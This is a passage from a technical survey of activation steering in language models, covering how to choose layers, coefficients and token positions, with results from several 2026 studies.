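The refusal intervention worked best at layer 20 in Qwen, layer 10 in Llama and layer 8 in Mistral. The contrast between Qwen and Llama is the most informative because both were tested at the same three layers, and the best layer was the latest of these in Qwen and the earliest in Llama. All three layers did poorly in Qwen, where even layer 20 moved 71% of inputs the wrong way.

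The rest of the table has similar problems. Mistral's candidate layers for refusal stopped at 12, while those for correcting misconceptions started at 19, so the two behaviours could not have shared a best layer. Eight of the table's twelve winning layers were at the edge of their grid, which is the number expected from picking one of three layers at random. The results make a universal best layer less plausible, but they are too coarse to locate the best layer for any of these behaviours.

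Da Silva and colleagues tested far more models, up to 36 from 14 families. The best layer for function vectors varied widely across models and tasks, and some models didn't respond at any layer. A function vector is the same wherever it is added, so this variation must come from where it is added, not from its source. They also tested task vectors, which replace the stream at one layer with activations from a prompt that contains examples. Even at the best layer, task vectors reached 90% of five-example accuracy in only 35% of model-task pairs. Their average accuracy over all layers was much lower than their peak, so choosing the wrong layer can greatly reduce accuracy.

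Da Silva and colleagues found no clear link between how hard a model was to steer and its number of layers, number of heads, hidden size or other architectural features. Further training had inconsistent effects. On average, instruction-tuned models responded better than their base versions to function vectors but worse to task vectors. A sweep on a base model may therefore be a poor guide to its chat version.

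These tasks have one-word answers, and neither method uses a difference in means, so the failure rates may not carry over to concepts in free text. Still, within one model, a layer that worked for a similar concept is a reasonable first guess, as the shared peaks in Llama 2 suggest. A new model needs a new sweep, even if it has the same number of layers as the old one.

### A pilot that found a band of layers

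A small sweep can be useful if the aim is to find a range of layers rather than the single best one. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, ran one for a writing tool whose sliders change the style of a draft. For each writing request, the tool samples 30 completions from Qwen3.5-4B and averages each one's activations over its tokens. PCA then finds up to three directions along which the completions vary most, and a second model labels each direction, for example as "formality" or "urgency".

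The tool adds these directions at each reply token with norm scaling:

Φ(h) = h + ‖h‖ Σ_k α_k v̂_k

Here α_k is the setting of slider k, which runs from −1.5 to 1.5. One slider at its limit adds a vector 1.5 times as long as the residual stream vector. PCA directions are orthogonal, so three sliders at their limits together add a vector 2.6 times as long as the residual stream vector.

To choose a layer, Mallavarapu and Gu tried layers 12, 16, 18, 21, 24 and 25 on four requests, with three directions for each request and layer, for a total of 72 configurations. For each configuration, they generated a reply at each end of the slider and used Llama 3 8B Instruct to judge the pair. The judge checked whether the replies differed clearly along the labelled dimension, stayed on task and were fluent, and whether they contained faults such as continuing the prompt.

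No layer was best for every request and direction. Layers 18 to 24 gave the most consistent balance between a visible change and a usable reply, while earlier and later layers tended to steer weakly or produce unstable text. Mallavarapu and Gu used layer 21, the middle of that range, for all requests. This is a sensible choice for a tool that must handle new requests, because layer 21 would probably still be usable if the best layer shifted slightly.

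The edges of the band are less certain. Each layer had only 12 configurations, which is weak evidence for including layer 24 and excluding layer 25. The tool also found new directions at each layer, so the sweep was partly comparing different concepts. And every layer had to work at a setting of 1.5, a limit that came from a separate inspection of settings between −3 and 3. A layer where interventions made the text unstable at 1.5 might have done well at 0.75.

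Sixteen people then used the tool at layer 21, each with four shared requests and one of their own. On a seven-point scale, their median rating was 5 for whether the text changed as they expected and 4.5 for whether a slider changed only what its label described. Layer 21 therefore worked outside the pilot, with some side effects. Participants didn't test other layers, so the ratings can't show that 21 was the best choice.

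### Signs that a sweep has failed

A multiple-choice score may not predict how a vector changes free text. In the 13B version of Llama 2, adding the sycophancy vector barely changed the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60. Yet when GPT-4 rated open-ended answers, Panickssery and colleagues found that steering had the intended effect on all seven behaviours. A sweep that relied on the multiple-choice score would have discarded a working vector.

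Scores based on the first reply token have the same weakness. Azizi and colleagues removed the most sensitive part of their difference-in-means vectors, usually 1 to 5% of the squared length. First-token scores barely changed, but at layer 13 of Mistral, the sentiment score of the full replies rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. A practical sweep uses first-token scores, which take less compute, to shorten the list of layers, then scores full replies to choose among those that remain.

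Free-text replies also need a suitable scorer. A keyword search classified 12% of the unmodified Mistral model's replies to harmful requests as refusals, while GPT-4o mini classified 52% as full refusals. The replies often described a request as illegal and unethical without using any of the phrases the search looked for. Reading about twenty replies would probably reveal a gap this large.

A vector with a positive average effect can still do nothing on some prompts and push others the wrong way, according to earlier findings cited in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). Recording the share of prompts with worse results helps reveal this. The final test should also include prompts in a different style, because vectors often transfer poorly when the prompt changes.

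A flat curve, where every layer scores about the same as the unmodified model, suggests that the concept can't be steered, but the cause may also be a bug or a setting that the sweep held fixed. When Da Silva and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on naming capital cities, function vectors had no useful effect at any layer until they included 128 heads. In GPT-J, an older model, two heads were almost enough for the same task, so a sweep with 16 heads would have succeeded there but been flat in Mistral. A very large coefficient is a quick test for a bug. If the reply remains normal, the program probably isn't changing the activations at all.

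If the score peaks at the edge of the grid, the best value may lie outside it. Extending the grid until the score falls on both sides of the peak solves this. For refusal in Mistral, layer 8 was the best of layers 8, 10 and 12, so the next candidates should have been layers 4 and 6. The same applies to coefficients. If the largest coefficient scores best at some layers and a moderate one at others, the comparison underrates the layers that would have scored higher with a larger coefficient.

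If the concept score keeps rising while fluency falls, the output is becoming incoherent. A reply that just repeats the concept's name can get a high concept score, so a sweep without a quality score tends to select the largest coefficient. Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers in free text because larger ones made the answers worse. The probability of an answer letter doesn't measure this loss of quality. A smaller coefficient at the same layer is the first fix to try. If no coefficient produces the concept before the text breaks down, the problem is the layer or the vector.

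Some damage leaves the text fluent. Azizi and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B towards refusal at layer 10 and gave it harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a process in Linux. A coefficient of 1 raised the share of false refusals from 4% to 16%, and at a coefficient of 2 the model refused 53% of the questions outright. These refusals would have scored highly on both concept and fluency, so only a development set that included harmless prompts could have exposed the problem.

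## Finding a good layer without testing every one

Most of the compute in a layer sweep goes to generating and scoring replies. Collecting the activations used to build the steering vectors takes much less, since a single pass over each example text gives the activations at every layer. Several recent methods use these activations to rank the layers, so that only a few need testing.

### Ranking layers by separation

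The main rule measures how cleanly the examples with the concept separate from the examples without it. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, apply it to difference-in-means vectors. At a given layer, let v be the steering vector and μ the midpoint between the two group means. Each activation a then has a coordinate on the line through those means:

κ(a) = 2 (a − μ) · v / ‖v‖²

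The scaling puts the mean of the examples with the concept at +1 and the mean of the others at −1, whatever the length of v. The discriminability index d′ is the gap between the means divided by the pooled standard deviation s of the coordinates:

d′ = 2 / s, with s = √(½ (var κ₊ + var κ₋))

Here is an invented case with two examples in each group:

| Layer | With the concept | Without it | s | d′ |
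|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5, 1.5 | −1.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 24 | −1, 3 | −3, 1 | 2 | 1 |

The groups are separate at layer 12 and overlap at layer 24, so layer 12 ranks higher. If the coordinates are normally distributed, a cut at zero would misclassify about 2% of examples when d′ is 4 and 31% when d′ is 1.

Hundia and colleagues tested the ranking on five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. Their full sweep tested five coefficients at each layer from 10 to 31, for a total of 110 runs. They then measured how much of the best layer's gain over the unsteered model they could recover by testing only the layer with the highest d′ (5 runs) or the top three (15 runs). The table gives medians over models and behaviours.

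| Activations used to build the vector | Top layer | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, for multiple-choice questions | 83% | 97% |
| Average over the reply tokens | 89% | 100% |
| Last prompt token ("prompt-only") | 80% | 99% |
| Last reply token ("last-token") | 33% | 90% |

The last three rows are for free text, where testing fewer layers matters most. With 32 validation prompts per run, a full sweep requires 3,520 replies, while testing only the top three layers requires 480.

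The labels "prompt-only" and "last-token" describe where a vector was extracted, not which tokens receive it during steering. For a prompt-only vector, Hundia and colleagues gave the model the same request under two system prompts, one asking for the behaviour and one for its opposite, and took the activations just before the reply. For a last-token vector, they used the final token of each reply. The weak result for last-token vectors is therefore no evidence against steering the last token, and the prompt-only results don't measure the effect of intervening on the prompt alone.

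Values of d′ are comparable only between vectors built in the same way. Across models and behaviours, the highest d′ ranged from 5.2 to 29.3 for prompt-only vectors and from 1.2 to 6.9 for vectors averaged over the reply, but d′ ranked layers more reliably with the reply averages. One likely reason is that opposite system prompts are easy to tell apart at many layers, whether or not those layers control the reply.

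A low d′ may be mostly noise, because d′ is measured on the same examples that define the vector. If two groups of n examples come from the same distribution, with independent noise of equal size in k directions, their d′ will still be around √(2k/n). With 128 examples per group, as in the free-text experiments, and 64 noisy directions, that is about 1. For last-token vectors, the highest d′ was sometimes as low as 0.9, so some of those rankings may have contained little information. Building the vector from half of the examples and measuring d′ on the other half removes this bias.

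The medians also don't show that d′ sometimes picks layers that work much less well than the best one. For hallucination in Llama, with prompt-only vectors, the layer d′ ranked first scored 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the best of its top three scored 0.60, while the best layer in the full sweep scored 0.97. Hundia and colleagues also don't compare d′ with choosing layers at random, which would recover much of the gain when many neighbouring layers work well.

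### A geometric score and a threshold

*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the opposite rule. It rescales each coordinate of the activations to the same variance, then subtracts the activation without the concept from the activation with it for each pair of examples. It treats these differences as points and scores each layer by the length of their minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. It then chooses the layers with the longest trees.

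On a single axis, differences of 3, 4 and 5 give a tree of length 2, and differences of 1, 4 and 7 give a tree of length 6. Both sets have a mean of 4, so they give the same steering vector, but TopoSteer ranks the wider set higher. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the examples vary more while the group means and the rescaling stay fixed, the tree gets longer and the separation gets worse. This explains why the two rules can disagree, but not why a wider spread should mark a good place to steer.

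The evidence for TopoSteer is therefore experimental. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with choosing a layer at random, a separation score, and LayerNavigator. The separation score is the share of variance along the steering vector that lies between the groups. For groups of equal size and activations on the same scale, it equals d′² / (d′² + 4), so it ranks layers in the same order as d′. LayerNavigator, an earlier rule, adds a second term to this score that measures how closely the individual differences align with the steering vector.

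The table shows the average probability, in percent, of the answer that matched the target trait across six yes-or-no personality tasks. Each method steered one layer.

| Model | Unsteered | Random | Separation | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
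| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

Choosing a layer by separation alone did worse than choosing at random in three of the five models. This comparison may understate the value of d′ because it used a coefficient of 1 at every layer, so a layer that needed a larger coefficient would have scored poorly. Hundia and colleagues searched five coefficients per layer and left out the early layers.

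TopoSteer's advantage over LayerNavigator is less clear than the headline result suggests. Nguyen and colleagues report that TopoSteer won 10 of 15 comparisons with one, two or three steered layers, but that was the unit-length version, which scales each difference to length 1 before building the tree. The main version won 7, lost 7 and tied 1. The more successful version also discards the size of the differences, which weakens the argument for the method, that this size contains information other rules miss.

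Qwen2.5 3B showed the largest gains. For conscientiousness, the unit-length version chose layers 33 to 35 and reached 84.9%, while LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23 and reached 51.6%. The model has 36 layers, so vectors added at layers 33 to 35 act almost directly on the answer token. That may work for a yes-or-no question but fail over a long reply.

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) filters layers instead of ranking them. It uses each layer's vector to classify the examples used to compute it, and steers at every layer where the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, exceeds 0.7. If 100 examples show the behaviour and the classifier flags 90, 70 of them correctly, F1 is 2 · 70 / (90 + 100) = 0.74, so the method steers at that layer.

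Many layers can pass, so the method also adjusts the coefficient at each layer and token. Where possible, it uses the largest value that keeps the activation within the normal range for texts with the behaviour. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, steering became less effective once the threshold rose above about 0.8. A strict filter can therefore exclude useful layers, but the tests don't show that the layers that pass are better than an equal number that fail. F1 also measures separation, so it has much the same weakness as d′.

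### Layers that read well and layers that steer well

A concept can be easy to read at a layer where changing it doesn't alter behaviour. For example, a concept computed at layer 10 and used by layers 11 to 18 may still be easy to read at layer 25, but adding a vector there is too late to affect the layers that used it. Good separation between examples may also reflect a difference in wording that doesn't affect the model's reply.

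Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose layers for reading and steering separately in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. For reading, they took the earliest layer where a difference-in-means probe best separated examples with and without the behaviour. For steering, they added vectors to the tokens of a transcript without the behaviour and asked the model whether the behaviour was present. With P as the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", the effect of steering is

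(P_steered − P_without) / (P_with − P_without)

If P is −0.6 for transcripts without the behaviour, 0.4 for those with it and −0.1 after steering, the effect is 0.5. They chose the five neighbouring layers with the largest total effect.

| Behaviour | Best layer for reading | Steering block |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High-stakes situations | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

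The reading layer fell inside the steering block for deception, but came nine or ten layers after the block for the other two behaviours. The test may have caused part of this gap, because only the transcript tokens received the vectors, and a vector added at an earlier layer had more attention layers left to carry its effect to the answer. The best layer could be later for an intervention on reply tokens.

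A change in the model's judgement of a transcript is also weak evidence of a change in its behaviour. When Bajwa and Poesio had the model write its own replies, the behaviour scores mostly stayed flat on new kinds of prompts. For sycophancy at a coefficient of 1, the difference-in-means vectors made the yes-or-no effect negative, while the behaviour score rose from about 1 to over 9 out of 10 and the coherence of the replies fell to around 3 or 4 out of 10. The blocks that are good for changing the model's judgement may therefore not be the best ones for changing what it writes.

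The free-text results from Hundia and colleagues are more direct evidence for the objection. With last-token vectors in Qwen, d′ for corrigibility, hallucination and sycophancy was highest between layers 24 and 30, but steering worked best between layers 14 and 18. For sycophancy, the best of the three layers with the highest d′ scored 0.52, compared with 0.84 for the best layer overall. The good results for vectors averaged over the reply show that the best layers for reading and steering are often close together, but d′ alone doesn't show whether they are.

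### Steering several layers at once

Bajwa and Poesio steered a block of five layers, each with its own vector, because the effect was spread across neighbouring layers. Steering a block makes it less important to find the exact best layer, but it also makes the intervention stronger. If the vectors point in similar directions, five with a coefficient of 1 can add up to nearly the same push as one with a coefficient of 5. This may explain some of the incoherent replies, since they had scaled each vector to move an average activation the full distance between the groups by itself.

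Intervening at more layers doesn't reliably help, even when the strength per layer stays the same. With LayerNavigator's choices, the average probability of the target answer in Llama 3B rose from 73.8% with one layer to 81.4% with two, then fell to 75.1% with three. With TopoSteer's main version, the average over all five models rose only from 78.0% with one layer to 79.4% with three. Reducing the coefficient as layers are added would show whether this gain came from the extra layers or the greater total strength.

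Adding the first vector changes the activations that later layers receive, so the other vectors and rankings may then be out of date. Nguyen and colleagues tested a sequential method that adds one vector, runs the examples through the steered model again, and recalculates the remaining vectors and scores before choosing the next layer. For TopoSteer's main version, this lowered the average slightly, from 79.3% to 79.1% with two layers and from 79.4% to 78.8% with three. The extra passes over the examples seem hard to justify for two or three layers.

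### Choosing a layer for each prompt

A layer that works well on average may still be wrong for many prompts. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) trained a small network to predict the best layer from the prompt. They tested it on 13 behaviours with two-choice questions, using difference-in-means vectors at the last token. Their measure, steerability, is how much the log-probability of the target answer minus that of the other answer rises when the steering coefficient increases by 1. They estimated it by fitting a line across seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5.

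To get training labels, Gadgil and colleagues measured steerability at every layer for each training prompt and recorded the layer with the highest value. They removed layers that were never best for any training prompt. A ready-made text encoder converts each prompt into a list of numbers, and the predictor learns to predict the recorded layer from these numbers. For a new prompt, the program encodes the text, predicts a layer and adds that layer's vector.

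| Model | Best fixed layer | Predicted layer | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.259 | 1.502 | 19% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 1.493 | 1.675 | 12% |

The share of prompts that moved in the intended direction rose from 75.4% to 84.6% in Llama and from 83.3% to 85.4% in Qwen. Steering every prompt at its best layer would have increased steerability by an average of 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. The predictor achieved roughly a third of that gain in Llama and a seventh in Qwen. It can help even when it misses the best layer, because steering at a prompt's second- or third-best layer still worked better on average than steering at the fixed layer.

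The predictor takes about 0.8 seconds to train and adds less than a second per prompt, but labelling its training data still requires a sweep over layers and coefficients. With 400 training prompts, 32 layers and six nonzero coefficients, that is 76,800 steered passes per behaviour. This is feasible for two-choice questions, and choosing a fixed layer would require the same sweep. In free text, every label would require generating replies and using a judge to assess them.

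Gadgil and colleagues also tested truthfulness and safety with full-sentence answers, and the predictor usually beat the fixed layer. These tests still compared the probabilities of answers written in advance. In a separate check, steering barely changed the fluency and coherence of generated replies, but the check didn't measure whether those replies were more truthful or safer.

Steering at the predictor's two highest-ranked layers increased steerability further, by 16% in Llama and 25% in Qwen, although this used two vectors instead of one. Adding a third layer reduced steerability slightly. Predicting a layer for each prompt helps most when the best fixed layer steers many prompts in the wrong direction.

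### When a shortcut is enough

For a difference-in-means vector averaged over reply tokens, testing the three layers with the highest d′ is usually enough. Each layer needs its own coefficient search on full replies. The top three may be neighbours, as they were for conscientiousness in Qwen2.5 3B, in which case testing all three adds little to testing one. Keeping the candidates at least three layers apart covers more of the model. If they all lie in the last third, adding two middle layers helps in case the concept is easiest to read in late layers but steering works better earlier. This takes ten more runs at five coefficients per layer.

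The time saved by a shortcut also depends on how much work it takes to score the replies. Nguyen and colleagues compared TopoSteer with W2S-Multi, a method that tests candidate layers on labelled prompts and learns which ones to steer for each new prompt. W2S-Multi averaged 81.3% and took 15.9 minutes on the six tasks, while TopoSteer averaged 78.9% and took 8.4 minutes. When a score depends on one answer token, skipping the tests saves only a few minutes and may reduce accuracy somewhat. A shortcut is much easier to justify when every test needs long replies and a judge to score them.

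A full sweep is the safer choice in these cases:

- The vector comes from the last reply token, or its d′ on held-out examples is close to zero at every layer.
- None of the shortlisted layers clearly beats the unsteered model, or the best one works only with a coefficient that damages the text.
- The intervention is a trained vector, an SAE feature or an adapter. Hundia and colleagues tested d′ only for difference-in-means vectors.
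- The aim is to compare methods, because a shortlist that suits one method may leave out the best layer for another.

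## Choosing between prompt tokens, reply tokens and all tokens

The experiments so far steered at different tokens. Cheng and colleagues added their refusal vectors at every token, Mallavarapu and Gu at each reply token, and Gadgil and colleagues at the last token alone. The choice of tokens determines how large the coefficient has to be, how much the quality of the reply drops, and sometimes which layer works.

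### What each option changes

A steering vector can affect a reply token in three ways. A program can add the vector directly to that token's activations, the token can attend to cached keys and values from steered tokens, or steering may have changed earlier words in the reply. The table separates the first way from the other two.

| Token set | Activations that receive the vector | Activations that change only through the cache and earlier text |
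|---|---|---|
| All tokens | Every prompt and reply token | None |
| All prompt tokens | Every prompt token | Every reply token |
| Last prompt token | That token only | Every reply token |
| All reply tokens | Every reply token | None, and the prompt stays unchanged |
| First few reply tokens | Those tokens | The rest of the reply |
| Selected tokens | The chosen tokens | Unsteered tokens that come after a chosen one |

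Steering meant to cover the whole reply can easily start one token too late. The model predicts the first reply token at the position of the last prompt token, so steering that starts at the first reply token doesn't affect that prediction. This matters when the first word determines the rest of the reply, as "Sorry" usually does for a refusal. Starting at the last prompt token avoids the problem.

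### Matching the coefficient to the token set

When only some tokens carry the vector, its contribution through the attention values is scaled by the share of attention those tokens receive. If a model has read a 20-token prompt and written 100 tokens, and a head attends equally to all 120, adding the vector only to the prompt tokens gives one-sixth of the contribution that adding it to every token would give.

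| Steered tokens | Share of the all-token effect | Coefficient needed to match all tokens at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 120 | 100% | 1 |
| 100 reply tokens | 83% | 1.2 |
| 20 prompt tokens | 17% | 6 |
| 4 tokens | 3.3% | 30 |
| 1 token | 0.8% | 120 |

A prompt token's share of attention also falls as the reply grows. One steered token out of 20 receives 5% when the reply begins and 0.8% after 100 more tokens.

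Real heads do not attend equally. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, give a version that uses the actual weights. Adding a vector with coefficient λ at every token in a set S has about the same effect on a head's output as adding it at a single token j with coefficient

β* = λ · (Σ_{i∈S} a_i) / a_j

where the a_i are the attention weights before steering. If λ is 0.1, the steered tokens receive 80% of the attention and token j receives 5%, then β* is 1.6. The match is exact when the vector leaves the attention weights unchanged, and the bound on the error grows with the vector's effect on the match between query and key. Zhu and Zhu tested the formula on 100 harmful requests with OLMo 3 7B, comparing one steered token with 128 tokens steered at 0.1. Of the strengths they tried, the predicted one gave the closest attention outputs on average.

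The formula still can't give a usable coefficient in practice, because attention weights differ between heads and change with each new token, so no single coefficient matches them all. The formula also leaves out the vector's direct effect on the MLPs, which Cheng and colleagues found to matter about as much for refusal as its direct effect on the values. Reply tokens get that direct effect only if they are steered themselves. But tokens that attend to a steered token pick up part of the change and pass it on in later layers, so one steered token can have more influence than its share of attention suggests.

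In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mainly study why the same vector works on some prompts and fails on others. To get a sensible range of coefficients to test for each token set, they set the maximum at the smallest coefficient where most replies began to turn into nonsense or heavy repetition. They used difference-in-means vectors and replies of at most 32 tokens.

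| Token set | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All reply tokens | 50 | 80 |

These are the upper ends of the tested ranges, and the best coefficients are presumably lower. They still show that a grid suited to one token set can be useless for another. A search from 0.5 to 4 would cover the whole range tested on all tokens but only a small part of the range tested on the last prompt token.

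Attention shares explain why a single prompt token in the table tolerated a larger coefficient than the full prompt. They don't explain why 32 reply tokens tolerated as large a coefficient as the single prompt token, at least ten times the full prompt's limit. Probably, a strong vector on every prompt token obscures the request, whereas the model can still attend to an intact prompt when only the reply is steered. The limit for reply tokens might have been lower with longer replies, because repetition and drift can take more than 32 tokens to appear.

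### When the right token depends on the layer

Information about a concept can move from one token to another partway through the model. A vector works only at a token whose activations later layers still use, so the best token for the intervention can change with the layer.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested steering on rhyming couplets. They gave models a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," followed by a newline, and let them write the second. For each layer and token position, they computed a difference-in-means vector between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another. They added each vector at its own layer and position with a coefficient of 1.5, then counted how often the second line ended in the target rhyme.

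| Model | Layers | Steering the last word | Steering the newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | Works in early layers, drops sharply near layer 30 | 85–95% success across layers 30–40 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64 | Works at every layer tested | No clear effect |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | Works at every layer tested | No clear effect |

In Gemma, a few attention heads in layers 28 and 30 copy the rhyme from the last word to the newline. At the newline, the strongest head gives 99% of its attention to the last word. Ma and Rui replaced the outputs of five heads with the outputs those heads would have had after a different rhyme word, and 57% of the completions switched to the new rhyme. Replacing the newline's entire residual stream at the best layer switched 63%. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, but the steering results used many more and show the same shift. An edit to the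 last word at layer 35 fails because the heads have already copied the rhyme.

A layer sweep at one token would therefore be misleading. In Gemma, a sweep at the last word would suggest that only early layers work, while a sweep at the newline would suggest that early layers don't work. Probes wouldn't show which token to edit, since they detected the coming rhyme at the newline in all three models. The model family doesn't predict the shift either, because editing the newline had no effect in the smaller Gemma 3 models.

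Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) found a weaker interaction in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*. When Llama 3.2 3B writes multiple-choice questions, it tends to make A the correct answer. Tang et al. took 200 questions where it had done so and steered it towards B at one of the last two tokens of the question text. At the second-to-last token, a difference-in-means vector worked best in layers 11 to 15 and changed over 22% of the answers at layer 13. At the last token, the same kind of vector had erratic effects across layers. A direction taken from a trained classifier did best there in layers 1 and 2, changing 16 to 17% of the answers.

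Tang and colleagues suggest that the last token doesn't give a useful vector because it is usually a question mark, whose activations vary too little. This explanation can't hold in general, since the last prompt token in a chat model is usually a fixed formatting token and steering at that token can work well. Tang and colleagues' probes also predicted the answer position better from the last token than from earlier ones, so the last token's activations did contain that information.

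When the behaviour depends on particular prompt tokens, testing a small grid of tokens and layers is safer than sweeping layers at one token. The program should find each token by its content rather than by counting back from the end, because the count can differ between models. Gemma treats a comma and newline as two tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them into one.

### Steering only the start of a reply

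An instruction in a prompt acts only through the cache and the text it leads to, yet it can influence a long reply. Zhu and Zhu asked whether a steered token could do the same. For one attention head, suppose an existing token has an attention weight a_t before normalisation and a value v_t, and an added instruction token would have a weight a_p and a value v_p. Steering the existing token matches the effect of adding the instruction token if it produces

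a′ = a_t + a_p

v′ = (a_t v_t + a_p v_p) / (a_t + a_p)

If v_t has weight 1 and v_p has weight 3, the steered token needs a weight of 4 and a value three quarters of the way from v_t to v_p. This keeps the total weight and the weighted sum of values the same, so the head's output is also the same. A suitable vector exists if some change to the token's activation alters its attention weight without altering its value.

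This result covers one head at one layer with the rest of the context fixed. The match can fail when the query changes, and steering more tokens tends to make the match harder to preserve. The vector also has to be built for a particular prompt. Zhu and Zhu report that these constructed vectors correlate highly with the difference-in-means vectors they used in their experiments.

Their method, Prefix Steering, steers only a few tokens, starting with the last prompt token, so a five-token prefix covers that token and the first four reply tokens. They compared prefixes of one and five tokens with steering throughout the reply on Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, expressing positive sentiment, being polite, putting the final answer to a maths problem in a box, and writing that answer in plain text. They steered both by adding the vector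 to the activation and by rotating the activation towards the vector without changing its length. To measure lost ability, they tested the steered models on exam questions or on the maths problems themselves.

The short prefixes often kept much of the effect of full steering and preserved more of the model's ability. In OLMo 3 7B, steering for longer made the model only slightly safer and lowered its accuracy on the exam questions more. Steering five tokens generally gave stronger control than steering one, but also lowered accuracy somewhat. Full steering, fading the vector out gradually and adjusting its strength at each token each had the strongest effect in some settings, but none of them consistently beat a short prefix on both control and accuracy.

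The maths formats are the most informative tasks because the format of the final answer appears only after the reasoning, long after steering has stopped. A refusal may need steering only for its first word. In one example, steering the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry" and continue refusing without further steering. Prompting worked well for boxed answers but less well for plain ones, perhaps because models tend to box mathematical answers. Steering was stronger for plain answers, where it would have to overcome that tendency.

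Either the cache or the reply's own words could sustain the effect, and the experiments don't distinguish between them. One could test this by keeping the opening words of a steered reply, recomputing the cache without the vector and letting the model continue. If the behaviour persists, the words are enough to sustain it.

The case for short prefixes has two weaknesses. First, the search for additive steering only tried coefficients a factor of ten apart (0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10), so it could easily have missed the best setting for full steering. Second, none of the tasks required a particular subject to keep coming up in a long reply. A reply can easily drop the Golden Gate Bridge after one mention, whereas one that starts politely tends to stay polite.

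### Steering a fraction of the tokens

Another way to reduce the damage is to keep steering throughout the text but skip some tokens. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) added the vector at each token with probability p. They built each vector from the SAE features that were most active on texts with the target behaviour, then steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B towards fear, sadness or less toxic text. They kept the coefficient at the value chosen for steering every token.

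Steering half the tokens in Llama preserved over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. For the two emotions, steering 70% of the tokens preserved over 75% of the effect. The toxicity result suggests that much of the steering was unnecessary, but the emotion result is close to what we would expect if the effect were proportional to the number of tokens steered.

In Gemma, perplexity and repetition both rose as the share of steered tokens increased. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and high values usually mean less fluent text. Skipping tokens helped fluency, but it also weakened the intervention. Steering half the tokens with a coefficient of 8 gives the same average push as steering all of them with a coefficient of 4. Showing that skipping tokens has a benefit of its own requires comparing those two settings. The best coefficient tended to rise as the share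 of steered tokens fell, as one would expect if the total push matters most.

Eshraghi and colleagues also tested a block method, in which one coin flip per text decided whether to steer the opening block (the first 32 or 64 tokens) or nothing. For fear in Llama, steering random tokens at p = 0.5 had about twice the effect of the 32-token block method at the same p. This is weak evidence against steering only the start, because half of the texts in the block condition received no steering. If the block were steered every time, its average effect would double and the two methods would be about level.

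Choosing tokens by their activations works better than choosing them at random. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, tested this on the same models and behaviours. Every method used the same vector, layer and coefficient and steered about the same share of tokens, so the methods differed only in which tokens they steered.

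Their simpler method, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), measures how far each token's activation already points in the desired direction and steers the tokens that fall below a threshold. The other, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), also keeps a record of recent tokens. At token t, it computes the shortfall e_t between a target level and the current alignment, updates a running average ē_t, and steers with probability

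p_t = p₀ + κ_p e_t + κ_i ē_t, limited to between 0 and 1

ē_t = (1 − β) ē_{t−1} + β e_t

In an invented example with p₀ = 0.3, κ_p = 0.1, κ_i = 0.2 and β = 0.25, a sudden shortfall of 1 raises the probability to 0.45. If the shortfall lasts, the running average approaches 1 and the probability rises towards 0.6. CLABS therefore steers more often during a sustained drift away from the behaviour than during a brief dip, whereas CFP can't distinguish the two.

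A controller of this kind can overshoot and start to oscillate. Eshraghi and colleagues analyze a simple linear model in which a fraction φ of the current alignment carries over to the next token and each steered token adds g. They prove that the controller is stable in this model if κ_p is at most φ/g and κ_i is below a second limit, which is higher when the running average has a longer memory. Real text generation is not linear, so the proof can guide the choice of settings but doesn't guarantee stability.

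When only a few tokens were steered, CFP and CLABS had two to three times the effect of random selection. With about half the tokens steered, CLABS achieved 89 to 92% of the full effect on the two emotions. Steering Gemma away from toxicity at every token raised the perplexity of its answers to ordinary requests from 23.0 to 41.2 (see table).

| Selection method | 20% of tokens steered | 50% | 80% |
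|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.6 | 30.2 | 39.9 |
| CFP | 23.1 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| CLABS | 22.8 | 23.9 | 26.5 |

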